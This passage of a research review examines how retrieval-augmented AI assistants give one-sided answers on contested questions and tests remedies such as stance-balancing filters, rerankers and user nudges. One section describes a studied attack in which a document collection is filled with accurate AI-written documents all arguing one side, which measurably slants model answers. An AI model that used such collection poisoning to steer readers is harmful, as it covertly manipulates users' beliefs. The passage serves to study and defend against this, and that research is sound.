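One reply is that answering the question someone asked is not deception. *Lying, deception, and related concepts* separates withholding information from both lying and deceiving, and no answer can include everything. A librarian who is asked for arguments for banning bottled water and brings a book of them has not deceived anyone. An assistant that always added the opposing arguments would ignore what the user wanted, and the user can always ask for them.

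This is a good defence of an answer to "give me the case for a ban", especially if the answer is labelled as one side's case. It is weaker for "should we ban bottled water?", because an undecided person who asks that will probably take the answer as a fair summary. Rogers and colleagues found that people judge a true but misleading statement more harshly when it answers a direct question than when someone volunteers it. They studied negotiators with something to gain, but their explanation, that asking a question shows what a person is unsure about, may apply more widely. The defence fails if the assistant turned a neutral question into one-sided searches, because the user never asked for one side.

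## Attempts to balance the evidence

Developers can try to prevent one-sided answers when the system ranks documents, when it picks which ones the language model reads, or when the user decides what to type and open. Leung and Urminsky changed people's beliefs with broader search results and chatbot answers. Instructions to look for contrary evidence helped most of Xiao and Yu's search agents that a wrong guess had misled. Chatbots that argued against their users had mixed results. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (October 2026) is the most direct test of balancing the documents themselves.

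### Adding accurate documents on one side

Yang and colleagues studied an attack in which someone fills a collection with documents that all argue for the same side. Fact-checking would not catch the attack because the documents are accurate. A leading query could give a model similarly one-sided evidence without an attacker, although the study did not vary the slant of its questions.

The test used 210 questions on 42 contested topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control over the counter. The collection held about 35 genuine arguments per topic, split almost evenly between the two sides. The researchers then added two to seven AI-written documents per topic, either all supporting or all opposing. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents. After settling their disagreements, they judged that all 252 took the intended side and made only claims that their sources supported.

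GPT-5 mini labelled each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1). The stance score is the average of these labels:

stance score = (supporting answers − opposing answers) ÷ all labelled answers

If 50 of 100 answers support a claim, 30 are neutral and 20 oppose it, the score is 0.30. The score excludes refusals and blocked answers, because counting them as neutral would make a system look more balanced just for declining to answer.

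The table shows the scores for Claude Opus 4.8, and how much closer to zero they came with the full remedy described below.

| Added documents as a share of a topic's arguments | Score when they support | Reduction with remedy | Score when they oppose | Reduction with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | 0.106 | −0.129 | 0.111 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | 0.216 | −0.197 | 0.173 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | 0.293 | −0.234 | 0.203 |
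| 18.9% | +0.373 | 0.350 | −0.325 | 0.313 |

The answers moved further as the researchers added more documents. The score was +0.043 with nothing added, and the highest share of added documents moved it by about a third of a point in either direction. That is equivalent to a third of the answers changing from neutral to one side, or a sixth switching sides.

Yang and colleagues tested four other models, but only at the highest share. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and Llama 4 Maverick scored between +0.318 and +0.495 with supporting documents added, and between −0.095 and −0.424 with opposing ones. These scores include any lean the models already had. Subtracting each model's score with opposing documents from its score with supporting ones removes that lean, and the difference ranged from 0.41 for Gemma to 0.81 for Llama.

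The added documents had this much influence partly because the retriever selected them disproportionately often. They made up 18.9% of the topic's arguments, but 35% of the five documents the language model read per question when they were supporting and 28% when they were opposing. The prompt also required an answer of three to five sentences based only on the documents, and did not allow the model to answer that the evidence was insufficient. A commercial assistant with more freedom might follow its documents less closely.

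### Two for, two against and one neutral

The remedy sits between the retriever and the language model:

1. The retriever returns 50 documents, and the top 20 become candidates.
2. A small classifier labels each candidate as supporting, opposing or neutral.
3. The filter takes the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and the highest-ranked neutral one.
4. If the candidates include too few of any kind, the filter looks further down, to rank 50. If it still finds too few, it fills the remaining places by rank, whatever the stance.
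5. An added instruction warns the language model that the documents may be unbalanced and asks it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

This reduced the score's distance from zero by between 0.106 and 0.350 across the eight tests in the table above. The two reductions at the lowest share could be due to chance. At the highest share, Yang and colleagues also tested the filter and the instruction separately.

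| Documents added | No remedy | Instruction only | Filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| Opposing | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

The filter did most of the work. An instruction to weigh both sides can't supply documents that the model hasn't received.

The full remedy also brought the other four models to between −0.034 and +0.063. Gemma's improvement with opposing documents could be due to chance, because Gemma had leaned only slightly to begin with. Classifying 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time Claude needed to write an answer. On an ordinary processor, it took 16% of Claude's answer time. The remedy needs no extra calls to the large language model.

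A system can score near zero even if every answer is one-sided, as long as it argues for one side on half the questions and against it on the other half. When the researchers added no documents, the score was close to zero without the remedy (+0.043) and with it (+0.033). But GPT-5.4 rated the answers' coverage of relevant arguments at 4.0 out of 5 without the remedy and 4.5 with it. Two human raters, who compared a sample of about 50 pairs, also found better coverage with the remedy, with average gains of 0.35 and 0.43. For someone who reads a single answer, this improvement may matter more than the stance score.

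### Why varied documents can still take the same side

Many search systems are already designed to avoid repetition. A common method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), chooses documents one at a time. It raises each candidate's score for similarity to the question and lowers it for similarity to the closest document already chosen.

Yang and colleagues gave MMR the same 20 candidates. With opposing documents added, MMR selected slightly fewer of them than the stance filter did (0.90 per question compared with 0.99), but its answers leaned further against the proposals (−0.148 compared with +0.038). MMR could still choose genuine documents that opposed the proposals. With supporting documents added, MMR scored +0.197 and the filter +0.153, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking five candidates at random was worse than either method, scoring +0.330 with supporting documents added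 and −0.234 with opposing ones.

MMR can also penalise documents that disagree. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) points out that two documents with opposite views may use similar words and so have similar vectors. MMR would then treat the second as a repeat of the first.

### When documents are missing or mislabelled

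The filter failed to meet its quota in ten of 420 cases, always because it found no neutral document. For example, on the question of whether it is wise to sell birth control over the counter, the top 20 documents included 11 that supported the proposal, nine that opposed it and none that were neutral. The filter gave the fifth place to another supporting document, and the answer supported the proposal with or without the filter.

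The more serious failure, in which the top 50 include no documents from one side, did not occur in the study because its collection contained 738 genuine arguments in favour and 740 against. On the open web, a leading query might return no opposing documents. The filter would then fill the empty places with more documents from the same side, leaving only the instruction, which had little effect by itself. A system would need to broaden the query before this kind of filter could help.

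Labelling errors are more common. In 23% to 30% of questions, the classifier mislabelled at least one of the five selected documents, usually by confusing support with opposition. In one case about electronic voting machines, two documents supported the machines by attacking online voting. The classifier labelled both as opposing, so all four places for arguments went to supporting documents. With the full remedy in place, answers based on mislabelled documents were not clearly more slanted, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

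### Training a reranker on slanted questions

A system can also learn to rank documents by how well they withstand the user's mistaken assumptions. In a May 2026 study, Liu and colleagues created training data by having a language model rewrite about 10,000 factual questions in five ways each. Some rewrites assumed a wrong answer, some included another false belief and some added an irrelevant sentence. For example, "Who is the CEO of Apple?" became "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?"

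A second model then answered each rewritten question using one document at a time. A document's score was the share of rewrites the model answered correctly with it. A document that led to the right answer for four of the five rewrites scored 0.8. Liu and colleagues trained a small reranker to predict these scores, so the finished system doesn't have to repeat the test for every search.

| Reranker | Neutral questions answered correctly | Rewritten questions answered correctly |
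|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.1% | 40.9% |
| Same training questions, each document judged separately | 54.3% | 48.0% |
| Liu and colleagues' version | 53.9% | 52.6% |

The new reranker improved accuracy by 11.7 percentage points on rewritten questions and by 7.8 points on neutral ones, so most of the gain came from better ranking in general. The drop in accuracy from neutral to rewritten questions shrank from 5.2 points to 1.3, which is the best evidence that the reranker resists slant. The benefit depended on the model that wrote the answers. The drop shrank from 6.9 points to 1.9 with GPT-4o, but only from 8.7 to 6.7 with Llama 3 8B.

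Reranking 100 documents instead of ten raised accuracy by 8.7 points. Documents that correct a false belief may rank low at first because they share few words with the question. The gain supports Yang and colleagues' decision to search below the top 20 when one side is scarce.

The method rewards correctness rather than balance, so it needs training questions with a known right answer. It could teach a system to resist the premise of "How does shark cartilage stop tumors?", but it could not be trained on whether to ban bottled water, because that question has no right answer to score documents against. A third of its test questions contained an irrelevant sentence but no slant.

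### Cues that encourage people to search more broadly

In *MetaCues*, Singh, Taneja and colleagues (2026) tried to change users' behavior. They asked 146 people to use a chatbot that searched the web to research either whether to ban social media for under-16s or whether to let students listen to music during exams. Half the groups saw messages every few minutes that encouraged them to open sources, ask follow-up questions or consider other perspectives.

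The researchers measured how much each person's queries differed in meaning. On the music question, the average rose from 0.28 without the messages to 0.34 with them (*p* = 0.045). On social media, the more controversial topic, the change from 0.23 to 0.26 could be due to chance. The messages had no significant effect on the number of queries, the time spent searching or the number of sources opened. The music result is weak evidence of an effect, because it is the only one below 0.05 among this many comparisons, and only just below.

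Even if the searches really are more varied, they might not broaden the range of views, since searches about music's effects on memory, mood and concentration could all be worded to find benefits.

The messages did make people more confident in their final judgements. Singh and colleagues suggest this may be because people engaged more deeply with the evidence, but acknowledge that confidence doesn't show how much people learned. If the messages had little effect on people's searches, greater confidence could be harmful.

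### Hiding results that agree with the user

Earlier research on ordinary search pages tested stronger measures. *This Item Might Reinforce Your Opinion* (Rieger, Draws and colleagues, 2021) studied 328 people with strong opinions on topics such as school uniforms. Each saw 12 search results, six on each side. For some participants, a warning about confirmation bias hid each of the four results that agreed with them most strongly, and they could click the warning to reveal the result. For others, the same warning hid four randomly chosen results.

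*Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics* (Rieger, Draws and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with 307 people, also tested warnings that left the results visible. The table shows the share of clicks on results that supported the participant's own side.

| Results page | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 58% | 53% |
| Warnings hid agreeing results | 34% | 34% |
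| Warnings hid random results | 54% | 56% |
| Visible agreeing results carried warnings | – | 41% |

Hiding agreeing results clearly reduced clicks on them, but possibly because people avoided the extra click, not because the warning made them think. In the 2021 study, hidden results made up a third of the page but received only about 10% of clicks, even when the researchers had picked them at random. If people spread their other clicks evenly over the eight visible results, two of which agreed with them, agreeing results would receive 10% + (90% × 2/8), or about 33% of clicks, which is almost exactly what they received.

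The follow-up supports this reading, since 56% of the people shown pages with hidden results never revealed any. Visible warnings seemed to reduce clicks on results that agreed with people's views by 12 percentage points, but judging by the published margins of error, this drop would probably not pass the researchers' own test for comparing pages. No page design detectably affected how much attitudes changed.

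In 2021, Rieger and colleagues cautioned that systems should hide results only for users' benefit, for example when users have agreed to it. After the second study, they concluded that hiding results risks manipulating people and recommended measures that strengthen users' own judgement.

### The false-balance objection

The main objection to an equal quota is that it can create false balance, because equal numbers misrepresent the evidence when most of it supports one side. *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* (2022) states the ideal behind such quotas, which is that a search engine should represent different perspectives on a controversial query in a balanced way, without favouring any of them.

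Suppose a fair sample of five documents would contain four that support a claim and one that opposes it. If each document doubles or halves the odds that the claim is true, as in Ruth's example, the fair sample multiplies the odds by eight. A balanced selection, with two documents on each side, leaves them unchanged. Readers who mistook the balanced selection for a fair sample would see no reason to change their minds, even though the evidence as a whole gave them a strong reason to.

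Balancing can also bring in worse documents. The filter searches further down the ranking for whichever side is scarce, and a side may be scarce because few well-informed people defend it. Amirshahi and colleagues' health tests suggest that this could make answers much less accurate. GPT-4.1 was right less than half as often with one helpful document and one AI-written misleading document as with a helpful document alone.

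Yang and colleagues' experiment could not have detected this problem. Its genuine arguments were almost equally divided, so an equal quota matched the collection, and zero was the goal on its main measure. The researchers chose topics without a widely accepted answer, which is a reasonable limit on when to use the filter. But the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a system applied the filter to a question that has an answer.

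There is less support for the worry that language models create false balance by giving more weight to fringe views when users express scepticism about science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models and found that none did this. A Llama model asserted the scientific consensus about three times as often when users expressed scepticism.

### Weighting the evidence instead of equalising it

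Agrawal and colleagues at Amazon propose that answers should represent opinions in proportion to how common they are. They used a language model to label the opinions in seller forums and hotel reviews before indexing them. The mix of positive and negative opinions in the retrieved documents then came 18% to 48% closer to the mix in the whole collection. In a blind comparison of 48 pairs of answers from the forum data, five of their coworkers preferred the new system's answer 79% of the time.

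This suits a question like "What do guests think of the pool?", where the spread of opinion is the answer. On a factual question, the popularity of an answer is weak evidence that it is true. An assistant that reproduced the web's proportions would pass on the bias in favour of medical treatments that White and Hassan found in Bing's index.

A second proposal is to weight documents by quality. Liu and colleagues' reranker comes close to this for questions with a right answer, since it favours documents that lead a model to that answer. For research questions, the assistant would need to recognise strong studies. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) offers a way to measure this ability. A model reads findings one at a time and, after each one, estimates the probability of a hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces a gene's activity in a particular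 type of cell. The weight of a finding is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds, so a finding that doubles the odds weighs about 0.69 whatever the model's earlier estimate. The method does not measure how a weighted answer affects readers.

An assistant could also state how much evidence each side has, such as 40 studies supporting a claim and five opposing it. Language models may handle such totals badly. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails. They then added new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved. A smaller change meant that the model had given more weight to the original evidence.

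An ideal reasoner would give the original evidence the weight of 64 tosses in either form. The models gave it the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when given the list, and 9 to 151 when given the count. Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. When a model first reasoned and wrote down the counts, the weight was between 58 and 67 tosses in both forms, but answers also followed the written count when it was wrong. Real evidence would be harder to weigh, because studies are seldom equally informative and independent of one another, as coin tosses are.

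Developers have tested parts of each proposal, but none of these experiments measured whether a weighted answer, or a statement of how much evidence each side has, helps readers understand a contested question more accurately.

### Who decides what the sides are

Balancing stances requires someone to define the stances. In Chen and Choi's collection, questions from the debate site Kialo average 2.9 perspectives, and those from the other two sources average 2.0. A quota for supporting, opposing and neutral stances has no separate category for a third option, such as taxing bottled water instead of banning it. Someone who prefers the tax might count as opposing the ban, alongside people who want no restrictions at all.

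The wording of the question also determines which documents count as for or against. In Yang and colleagues' voting example, the topic was whether electronic voting machines are the best way to vote, but the question asked about a preference for "digital voting methods". The two mislabelled documents praised voting machines but condemned online voting, which is also digital. Someone who read only the question might reasonably disagree about their stance, and better classifiers won't remove this ambiguity.

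Researchers have mostly identified contested questions by looking for disagreement among people. Yang and colleagues used a public list of controversial issues, while Chen and Choi used debates and opinion surveys. Agrawal and colleagues chose subjects on which sellers or hotel guests expressed mixed feelings. These methods are practical, but people can disagree about a question that the evidence has largely settled, or agree on one that it hasn't, such as whether a popular remedy works when nobody has tested it properly.

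Yang and colleagues' system has no separate step for this decision. The filter applies the same quota to every question, and the added instruction is for the language model to reflect both sides "if the question is genuinely contested". By then, the model has already received two documents for and two against, whether or not the question is contested.
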